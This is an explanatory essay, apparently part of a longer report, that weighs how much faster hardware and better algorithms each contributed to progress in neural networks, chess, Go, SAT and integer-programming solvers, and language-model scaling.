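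This is good evidence that the 1989 workstation could have run a much better digit reader if LeCun had known what researchers know now. But the improvements also used more compute. Karpathy estimated that modern methods would have lengthened the original training from three days to almost twelve. He trained the version with only the extra data for 100 passes through 50,000 images, which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months.

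Karpathy also knew in advance which ideas were worth trying. Fifty runs of the original length take 75 minutes on his laptop, but would have taken five months in 1989. Even so, he soon ran out of improvements. A tiny transformer did no better than the convolutional network, and several famous later inventions help only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further.

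### Did AI wait for datasets?

The 2017 reissue of the AlexNet paper called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross had made a more general version of this argument a year earlier, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each of six celebrated advances, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset released.

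| Advance | Years after the algorithm | Years after the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies photographs (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |
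| Average | 18 | Just under 3 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of good datasets, rather than of algorithms, had held AI back. His evidence is too weak to support much. He chose six successes and no failures, so his sample excluded datasets that sat unused for decades. He also dated each algorithm from an early version, although the successful programs used improved ones. Deep Blue is an odd example, because it relied far more on fast search than on its library of grandmaster games.

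He also left out hardware, which would probably have shown an equally short lag. When AlexNet won, its graphics cards had been on sale for two years and ImageNet was three years old. People usually build record-breaking systems with recent machines and recent data, so we cannot tell from a short lag which of the two they had been waiting for.

Speech recognition gives a better test, because its researchers had large labelled datasets long before 2012. In 2009, Hinton's group used a pretrained network to identify speech sounds in a standard collection of recordings that was about twenty years old. Its error rate was 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier system. Since the recordings had been available all along, the delay must have come from slow computers, inferior methods or both. Data was a real obstacle for photographs. Earlier collections had only tens of thousands of labelled images,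 and AlexNet overfitted even with 1.2 million. Li's project depended on a web full of photographs and on thousands of people labelling them online, so the shortage was partly a matter of how many people had computers, rather than how fast those computers were.

### Could it have happened sooner on a supercomputer?

In 2002, research workstations were far too slow to train modern neural networks, but the fastest supercomputer was fast enough. Japan's Earth Simulator opened that March and ran at 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in the standard speed test, according to the timeline in JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES1) System Overview*. At that speed, it could have trained AlexNet in about four hours.

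It could even have trained OpenAI's GPT-2. Estimates of GPT-2's training compute are around 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the lower figure,

10²¹ FLOP ÷ (3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly eleven months. The higher figure gives about 21 months. So in principle the hardware for GPT-2 existed some fifteen years before anyone built it.

In practice, training GPT-2 would have taken longer. The speed test involves solving a huge set of equations, which suits a supercomputer well, while training programs often reach only about a third of a machine's theoretical maximum speed. At that rate, training would have taken two to five years. It would also have needed 24 gigabytes of memory, because GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and training usually stores four numbers for each, at four bytes a number. The Earth Simulator's 10 terabytes were more than enough, but they were divided among 640 units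 with 16 gigabytes each, so programmers would have had to spread the network over at least two units.

Cost was a much bigger obstacle. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* gives the machine's price as ¥60 billion, well over $400 million at the time. Japan had built it to model the climate and the solid earth, and a selection committee decided which projects could use it. A neural-network researcher would have had to request the whole machine for a year or more to test an unfashionable method at a scale nobody had tried. By 2019, the same amount of computation cost roughly $40,000.

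The text would probably have been easier to find than ImageNet's labelled photographs. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so it needs no labels, and the web already contained billions of pages in 2002. OpenAI selected GPT-2's training text partly by following links that Reddit users had recommended. Reddit did not exist in 2002, but other ways of filtering might have worked.

The largest gap in 2002 was the method. Google researchers published the transformer only in 2017, and the LSTM, the best design available in 2002, uses large amounts of compute less efficiently. Nobody in 2002 had evidence that a language model would acquire new abilities just by becoming larger. OpenAI, by contrast, had already trained a smaller model, GPT-1, and seen that it was useful.

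A smaller experiment would have been possible, however. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 37 hours on one RTX 3090, a gaming card whose nominal speed in ordinary arithmetic is almost the same as the Earth Simulator's. The supercomputer might have done something similar in a few days. The resulting model would have written mostly grammatical text that soon lost coherence, which might have justified a second experiment. The Earth Simulator was therefore fast enough in 2002 for someone who already knew what to build, but it was little help to people trying to find out, because they could not use it for hundreds of failed attempts.

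In 2026 dbrll trained a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. The model learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits in five and a half minutes. The first version, in Fortran, would have needed about six and a half hours. Most of the seventyfold speedup came from choosing separate learning rates for different parts of the network and replacing decimal arithmetic with whole numbers and lookup tables. The finished program and its data fit in 32 kilobytes of memory.

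This shows that a 1970s computer can perform every step of the method, but the network has only 1,216 weights, about 100,000 times fewer than the smallest GPT-2, and a conventional program can do its task, reversing eight digits, instantly. dbrll also tested the arithmetic on modern software before running it on the old machine. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1976 could have shown that it worked, but not that it was useful.

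### The hardware lottery

The amount of computing power is only part of the explanation, because different machines suit different methods. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a name for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Ordinary processors, which fetch data from memory piece by piece, run if-then rules well but multiply large tables of numbers slowly. The popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic, so a student who wanted to work on neural networks had to struggle with both the hardware and the software.

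Google's best-known neural network of 2012 learned to recognise cats using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. LeCun had trained a network with several layers on ordinary processors in 1989, and Google had just done so on a huge scale, so Hooker overstates the case in writing that this was impossible. GPUs still mattered because many researchers could afford a gaming card and very few had 16,000 processor cores.

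Machines built specially for neural networks had not solved the problem. In the early 1990s Bell Labs made a chip called ANNA that ran a digit-reading network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. It stored weights with six bits of precision, enough to run a trained network but too coarse for ordinary training, so it did little to help people find better networks. Bell Labs abandoned it in favour of general-purpose signal processors, and within two years reconfigurable chips were as fast. LeCun concludes that researchers need hardware that is cheap, flexible and easy to program, and he thinks the hardware they have affects which ideas occur to them.

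The thirtyfold speed advantage of GPUs is about five doublings, or seven to eight years of progress if ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months. Training AlexNet took five or six days on Krizhevsky's two GPUs and would have taken nearly a year on one ordinary processor of about 2009. Without the GPUs developed for video games, a graduate student might have had to wait until around 2020 to train such a network, and probably longer, because ordinary processors were no longer improving so quickly. A company with thousands of processors could have done it sooner. On this rough estimate, GPUs brought the date forward by years. The overall growth of computing power since 1989 mattered far more, because LeCun's Sun workstation would have needed about 60,000 years for the same training.

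Hooker's argument also gives a reason to doubt that the methods that won were the best ones. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to design and takes two or three years, so manufacturers design chips for the kinds of network that customers already use. Capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects better from unfamiliar angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for multiplying tables of numbers. They may also be a worse idea. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware, and the same uncertainty applies to every method that researchers dropped because it was slow on the machines they had.

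## In games and mathematical solvers, how much did faster machines contribute?

Games and mathematical problems allow a cleaner test than neural networks do, because many of the old programs still run. Starting with an old program on an old machine, a researcher can change only the machine to measure the gain from hardware, or only the program to measure the gain from better methods.

The two gains multiply. A machine that runs ten times as fast, with a program that needs a tenth as many steps, finishes a hundred times sooner. Researchers therefore divide the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

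log(total speed-up) = log(speed-up from hardware) + log(speed-up from methods).

The best-known example comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, and an advisory council to the US president publicized it in 2010. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speed-up. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and the algorithms about 43,000 times more efficient. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are 3 and 4.6, so on a logarithmic scale hardware contributed about 39% of the speed-up and algorithms about 61%. The new computers alone would have cut the 82 years to a month, and the new algorithms alone to 17 hours.

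This is a single benchmark, and in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen it to show a large speed-up. Grace found a similar problem with logical satisfiability (SAT), the task of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a given set of conditions. SAT programs improved by only 5% to 15% a year in competitions that kept the hardware fixed, but much faster on collections of problems that people had picked afterwards.

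### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. Grace cites an estimate that a program has to run six times as fast to see one more move ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. Strength therefore grows with the logarithm of speed.

Players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a lead of D points should score

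1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 76% for a 200-point lead. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his program Belle play each other, identical except for how far they looked ahead. Each extra move was worth about 200 points. Since it takes about 2.6 doublings of speed to see one more move, each doubling was worth about 77 points. Other estimates are of the same order:

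| Evidence | Elo points per doubling of speed |
|---|---|
| Matches between versions of Belle, 1970s | About 77 up to a rating of 2,000, then fewer |
| The Deep Blue team's planning estimate, 1995 | About 60 |
| Tests of the program Rybka, which doubled the number of machines | 30 to 60 |
| The Stockfish developers' formula, 2023 | About 99 |

The last figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which uses the formula to convert the program Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency gains. The gain per doubling depends on how far a program already looks ahead. Houdini 3 gains 237 points when it goes from 8,000 to 16,000 positions per move, but only 79 when it goes from 2 million to 4 million.

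Given the methods its designers had, Deep Blue needed its fast hardware to beat Kasparov. IBM built it from 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, and in 1997 it won under standard tournament time controls, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes. Its team estimated that a machine a hundred times slower would have played about 400 rating points worse. Such a machine would have been a strong player, but no match for a world champion.

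Better methods have since made that hardware unnecessary. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) reports tests of Stockfish 8, a later program without neural networks, at a range of simulated speeds. It played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, on 68 MIPS. A 486 desktop computer offered 70 MIPS in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. Moravec had estimated that an ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, over 40,000 times as much. That comparison overstates the gain from new methods, because Deep Blue used computing power inefficiently even by 1997 standards. Comparing the best desktop programs of each period, Hippke estimated that better methods had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

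The estimate is imperfect because Hippke slowed the program by limiting how many positions it could examine, and did not reduce its memory to what a 1994 desktop had. But the error in computing power is probably around 20%, which matters little when the saving is at least a hundredfold.

This is the clearest case so far of a new method succeeding on an old machine. With the right program, a 1994 computer could have played chess at champion level, so there was a hardware overhang. But Stockfish's developers had much more computing power than a 486. They test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays enormous numbers of games to find out which changes help.

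Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that evaluates positions with a neural network. It would reach about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, a desktop processor of the mid-1990s, but nobody could have trained the network on such a computer. Stockfish 8 needs half as much compute to play at that level.

#### How much of the progress was hardware?

Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and judged the data consistent with hardware contributing about half of that. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 50 points, hardware adds 25 points a year. This estimate is rough, because hardware's share would be 30% if each doubling added 30 points and 77% if it added 77.

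Rating lists often mix the effects of faster hardware and better programs. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, nearly all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008, when the association had just moved to faster computers and a new version of the program Rybka had just taken the lead. Grace found that both contributed. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which suggests an effect from the hardware, and other lists jumped at the same time without changing their hardware, which suggests an effect from Rybka.

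In 2021 Hippke ran an old chess program on new hardware and concluded in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress. Another comparison puts hardware's share higher. Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute that the winner, Fritz, used. Between Fritz and Stockfish 8, the cost of compute fell by well over a thousandfold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for at least 64% of the combined gain.

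The results differ because programmers write for the machines they have. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* recommends comparing old and new programs on both old and new machines. On an old machine, the comparison measures how much better programmers have become at the original task. On a new machine, it also measures how well they have adapted to faster computers, and the old program looks worse because its author had no reason to design it for so much speed. Hardware's share of the progress has no single correct value, and any estimate between a third and two-thirds is defensible.

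Still, progress since 1997 cannot have come from examining more positions. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, while the ordinary desktop processor that Hippke's source for modern ratings used examines about 9 million. Yet *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives Stockfish a rating of 3,547 in 2021, 665 points above the highest rating any human has achieved. Programmers learned which moves to ignore and how to judge positions better. In 2020 Stockfish's developers also replaced much of their hand-written scoring with a small neural network, which produced a sudden jump in efficiency.

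### Go

Go was much harder for the same approach. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. A program can also roughly estimate who is winning at chess by counting the pieces, but Go has no equally simple measure. Looking further ahead helps little if a program can't tell which of the resulting positions are good.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided this problem. To judge a move, the program plays the game to the end many times, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how often it wins. It then plays more of these trial games from the moves that look promising. The rules of Go determine who won each trial game, so the programmer doesn't have to describe what a good position looks like. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board, but not yet on the full 19 × 19 board.

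The method also gave Go programmers a way to use large computers, because doubling the computing power doubles the number of trial games. Grace found that each doubling was worth around 100 Elo points, which means a program would beat a copy of itself running on half the computing power about 65% of the time. The gain shrank as programs got stronger. In 2008 the developers of the program MoGo ran it on a supercomputer.

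Over three decades, Go programs improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is one free move at the start for the weaker player. Grace again thought hardware could account for about half of the improvement. Progress varied from year to year. In one series of matches against strong young players, the head start computers needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, but it did not fall during a separate three-year period.

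AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, including one that suggested moves and another that estimated who was winning. These networks learned from records of human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

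Better methods could replace much of that power, as the next version showed. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, which had used 48. Its largest network played at about professional level without any search, by choosing the move it rated highest. Evaluating one position took that network about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a good desktop computer of 2006 could have done in a few seconds.

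Training it was another matter. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, with roughly 200 moves in each and 1,600 positions examined per move:

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × (3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Producing the program by this method would have taken the 2006 desktop about a million years. Even Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, would have needed about nine years. So the computing power available in 2006 was enough to run a professional-level Go program, but not to produce one this way.

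### Logic problems on old and new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested SAT programs, called solvers, from 1996–2003 and from 2016–2019, each on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by the three solvers in each group.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
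|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 problems solved if a problem counts when any solver in the group solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The table also shows that the new computer and the new solvers helped more together than the sum of their separate gains. The new computer let the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. If the gains simply added up, the new solvers on the new computer would have solved about 121 problems instead of 191. About half of the total improvement therefore came from combining the two. Some of this may be due to the scoring. A problem counts only if a solver finishes it within 15 minutes, and many problems may have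 needed both speed-ups to meet that limit.

The gain from faster hardware varied widely between methods, which the averages don't show. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written several solvers in a uniform style, so their underlying ideas can be compared. The older method guesses values one at a time, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Knuth's version of it solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress didn't help it. Adding a step that simplifies each problem in advance raised the number solved on the new computer to 45.

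Solvers that use clause learning, which spread in the late 1990s, also work out why each contradiction arose and record the reason as a new condition, so they never explore the same dead end again. Knuth's version of this method went from solving 31 problems to solving 98 on the faster computer, because the better method could make use of the extra speed.

Fichte and colleagues left out very large modern problems that would not fit on the old computer, because they needed problems that both groups had some chance of solving. They also used only solvers that run on a single processor. Both choices probably led them to understate the value of new hardware. Developers had also long used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which favours the new programs.

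### Planning and scheduling

Businesses use linear programming to find the best use of limited resources, such as how much of each product a factory should make. Integer programming adds the requirement that some of the answers be whole numbers, because an airline can't assign half an aircraft to a route. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial solvers from both ends of that period. To measure the speedup from hardware, the researchers ran one old program on a Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. To measure the speedup from algorithms, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new ones were about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at integer programming.

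The table below converts these and other results into shares. It includes solver developer Robert Bixby's earlier study of linear programming, which Koch and colleagues summarise, and a result that Grace quotes about simulating magnetic materials.

| Problem | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from methods | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's production planning, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 39% |
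| Linear programming, 1987–2001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 58% |
| Integer programming, 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 43% |
| Simulating magnetic materials, 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 30% |

The shares are surprisingly similar for such different problems, and Hanson has suggested that this is because faster computers let researchers explore more algorithms. The lowest share comes from a report that argued for funding large simulations. Commercial interests may also affect these studies. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed a widely used 21-year comparison and had an incentive to show progress. But that comparison stopped each solver at a time limit, which made the slow early ones look better than they were.

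The averages also leave out the 149 of 240 standard integer-programming problems that no old solver could solve within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes. Koch and colleagues declined to express this as a single speed-up, because the figure would depend on how long the old solvers were allowed to run. The speed-up is 37 times if they are stopped after an hour and 335 times if they are stopped after a day.

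The reason is how the solvers work. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the answer includes 2.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 2 and another with at least 3, and keeps splitting until it can prove which answer is best. A faster computer works through more cases per second, while a better method rules out most of them in advance. On one problem, the old solver on the old computer needed 28,354 cases and more than 32 hours, but the new solver on the new computer needed one case and less than three seconds.

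More speed alone lets mathematical solvers finish surprisingly few additional problems. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that the old solvers finished after more than two hours but within a day, so giving them twelve times as long made little difference. They observed that when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, the reason is nearly always a better algorithm. After that, faster hardware and better algorithms both reduce the solving time, and once the problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware.

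Memory is an exception. In 2008 a researcher published a linear-programming problem with 29 million variables that needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had then. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. A later computer with far more memory and 88 processor cores took 16.5 hours.

None of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020, because the calculations involve mostly zeros, which those chips handle poorly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that this has begun to change for linear programming. It also stresses that no single technique explains the gains, which came from decades of small improvements to many parts of the solver.

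### Textbook algorithms

People study the progress of solvers partly because it has been impressive. Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this selection bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of all the known ways to solve one problem exactly, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for every improvement in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

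About half of the families had hardly improved. Some had reached the mathematical limit, and others may have received little attention. But 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, far faster than hardware. These were mostly problems where the first known method took exponentially more steps as the number of items grew. If each added item doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more items, so faster hardware is almost no help. A method whose work grows as the square or cube of the number of items makes the problem practical.

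Algorithms tend to improve in rare leaps, whereas hardware has improved steadily. In 1971, for example, Knuth found a much faster way to arrange data so that a computer can look it up quickly, reducing the work from exponential to cubic. Two other researchers improved on his method the same year, and Sherry and Thompson count no better exact method since.

The value of a better algorithm also depends on the size of the problem:

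| Number of items | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Some of the gains credited to algorithms also depended on better hardware. A method that is only slightly better for a thousand items can be far better for a billion, but nobody benefits until computers can store and process a billion items.

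These results provide little direct evidence about AI. Sherry and Thompson counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer and judged each by its worst case. Chess programs and neural networks give good answers without that guarantee. A few of the improvements are also purely theoretical. The fastest known ways to multiply large tables of numbers, for instance, save steps only for tables too large for anyone to use. But the survey does show that Grötschel's example is not typical, and that decades can pass without anyone finding a better method for a problem.

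### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso attribute more of the progress to hardware than most of these experiments suggest. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

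| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three to seven days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast length | Error about 0.3 °F smaller | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

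In every field, each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount. This is why exponential growth in hardware was so important. It also suggests that progress will slow if that growth slows, unless better methods make up the difference.

The percentages measure how closely performance rose with computing power, not how much of the improvement came from hardware. Suppose that computers and algorithms both double in efficiency every two years. Performance then rises steadily, and so does the logarithm of computing power, so the line fits perfectly and R² is 100%, even though hardware accounts for only half of the improvement. In these fields, methods were improving at the same time as hardware. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing their result as including the changes in algorithms that were needed to use the extra power.

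There are two arguments that more computing power causes better results in these fields. Engineers run experiments, such as giving a weather model twice as long to calculate, and find that the results improve. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger computers, which they would hardly have done if the extra power made no difference. Both are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, but neither shows how much of the historical progress it caused.

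The data vary in quality. For chess, computing power means positions examined per second, which also rises with more efficient code. Weather forecasters gained satellites as well as supercomputers. For protein folding, only five entries out of about 200 papers reported enough to estimate the computing power. One was the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose figure is a guess based on a similar program. The next version, AlphaFold 2, had a new design and achieved the highest score.

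The oil result is the weakest. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but had usable data from only one. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. A gain of 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by 228 points, which is impossible. The model offsets this with an assumption that drilling became 14 points harder each year, but the data can't reliably separate these two large, opposite trends.

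Go has the lowest percentage and the most obvious jumps from new methods. Programs with similar computing power differed widely depending on whether they used tree search or neural networks.

### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew on this history in *The Bitter Lesson*, where he wrote that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately ...". Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, because that helps immediately and they treat computing power as fixed. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and programs that can use it eventually overtake the hand-crafted ones. In the physicist Michael Nielsen's summary of the argument, the winning methods are search and learning.

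Chess and Go fit this well. Deep Blue's search beat programs that tried to imitate how masters think, and Stockfish improved when a neural network replaced much of its handwritten rules for scoring positions. Solvers also rely on search, but they fit less well because much of their progress came from what Koch and colleagues call "tricks for the bag", many of which exploit the structure of particular kinds of problem.

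Sutton's lesson was advice to researchers on which methods to choose, and it assumes that somebody has found a method that improves with more computing power. It doesn't imply that hardware is enough. People had to invent tree search, clause learning and self-play. Before 2006, Go programmers had no good way to turn a faster computer into a much stronger player. Hippke reads Sutton as saying that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two at most. If Sutton meant that, he was wrong about chess, where better programs reduced the computing power needed to play at Kasparov's level by at least a hundredfold.

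The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in a blog post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity was still just as necessary but had moved to other parts of the work. People still have to design convolutional networks, choose the training data and develop special chips. Brooks added that the growth of computing power was slowing and that large networks use a lot of electricity. He thought a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

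AlphaGo Zero supports both views. It became stronger than its predecessor without training on human games, as Sutton would have expected. But DeepMind gave it the rules of Go, a convolutional network and a form of tree search, and without those the same hardware would not have been enough for it to learn the game.

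## How much of the progress in neural networks is due to computing power?

Language models improve with compute so regularly that developers can estimate the gain from a larger training run before paying for it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, contains the best-known measurements of this. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that better methods had contributed more to recent progress than compute had.

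### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers call the error in these formulas the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss for that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens that it did not train on.

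Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of Chinchilla rebalancing, and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it learns from more text. The 1.69 never shrinks, because even a perfect model could not foresee every word that people write. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so each compute budget has a best balance between size and text:

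| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.69 + 0.142 + 0.173 = 2.005 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.69 + 0.100 + 0.121 = 1.911 |

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by less than 5%, and the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 13.5% to 14.8%. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the part above 1.69, falls by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and also found small but dependable returns, though with their constants ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by about a third.

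Nobody can tell from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.911 can do that a model with a loss of 2.005 cannot. Kaplan's 2026 post gives examples of how far loss and ability can diverge, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the post, reports them in detail. The losses below were measured on OpenAI's own test text, so they cannot be compared with the ones above. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

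| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. That training came after pretraining, so the loss measured at the end of pretraining can't reflect it.

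The formula also applies only to a fixed method. Its constants describe one kind of network trained on one kind of text, and a better design or better text produces a new curve. The advice on how to use compute has changed too. Kaplan's 2020 study recommended larger models and less text than Hoffmann's did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts this mistake, along with the use of LSTMs, among the few that made a large difference. To measure how much progress is due to compute, researchers have to separate movement along a curve, which comes from compute, from shifts to a better curve, which come from methods and data.

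### Estimates from images and text

Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They estimate that cheaper hardware would have cut the cost of the same training only 11-fold, so better methods reduced the cost of a fixed result more than cheaper hardware did.

In the largest training runs, compute contributed more than better methods did. The compute used in these runs grew about 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, partly because developers spent much more money, while methods became about 25 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for 80% of the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The 300,000-fold figure is much larger than the 11-fold figure because it measures how much computation companies bought, while the 11-fold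 figure measures the change in its price.

*Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a formula based on scaling laws to published ImageNet results, without retraining any models. It estimated that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, or reduced it about 2.5-fold a year, though the data were compatible with halving times from four to 25 months. It attributed about 45% of the improvement in accuracy to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

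They calculated these shares with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In the SAT-solving experiment, for example, the 2019 computer let old solvers finish 27 more problems than the old computer did, and new solvers 97 more, so its Shapley value is the average, 62. The same calculation gives 76 for the new solvers, and the two add up to the whole gain of 138 problems. The method splits evenly the part of the gain that neither the computer nor the solvers could have produced alone.

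In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total saving over that period at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, the 2024 study attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs.

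### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss is a poor way to compare models from different companies, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Benchmarks avoid this problem, but each one is useful only for a short time, since early models score close to zero and later models get close to full marks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

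expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

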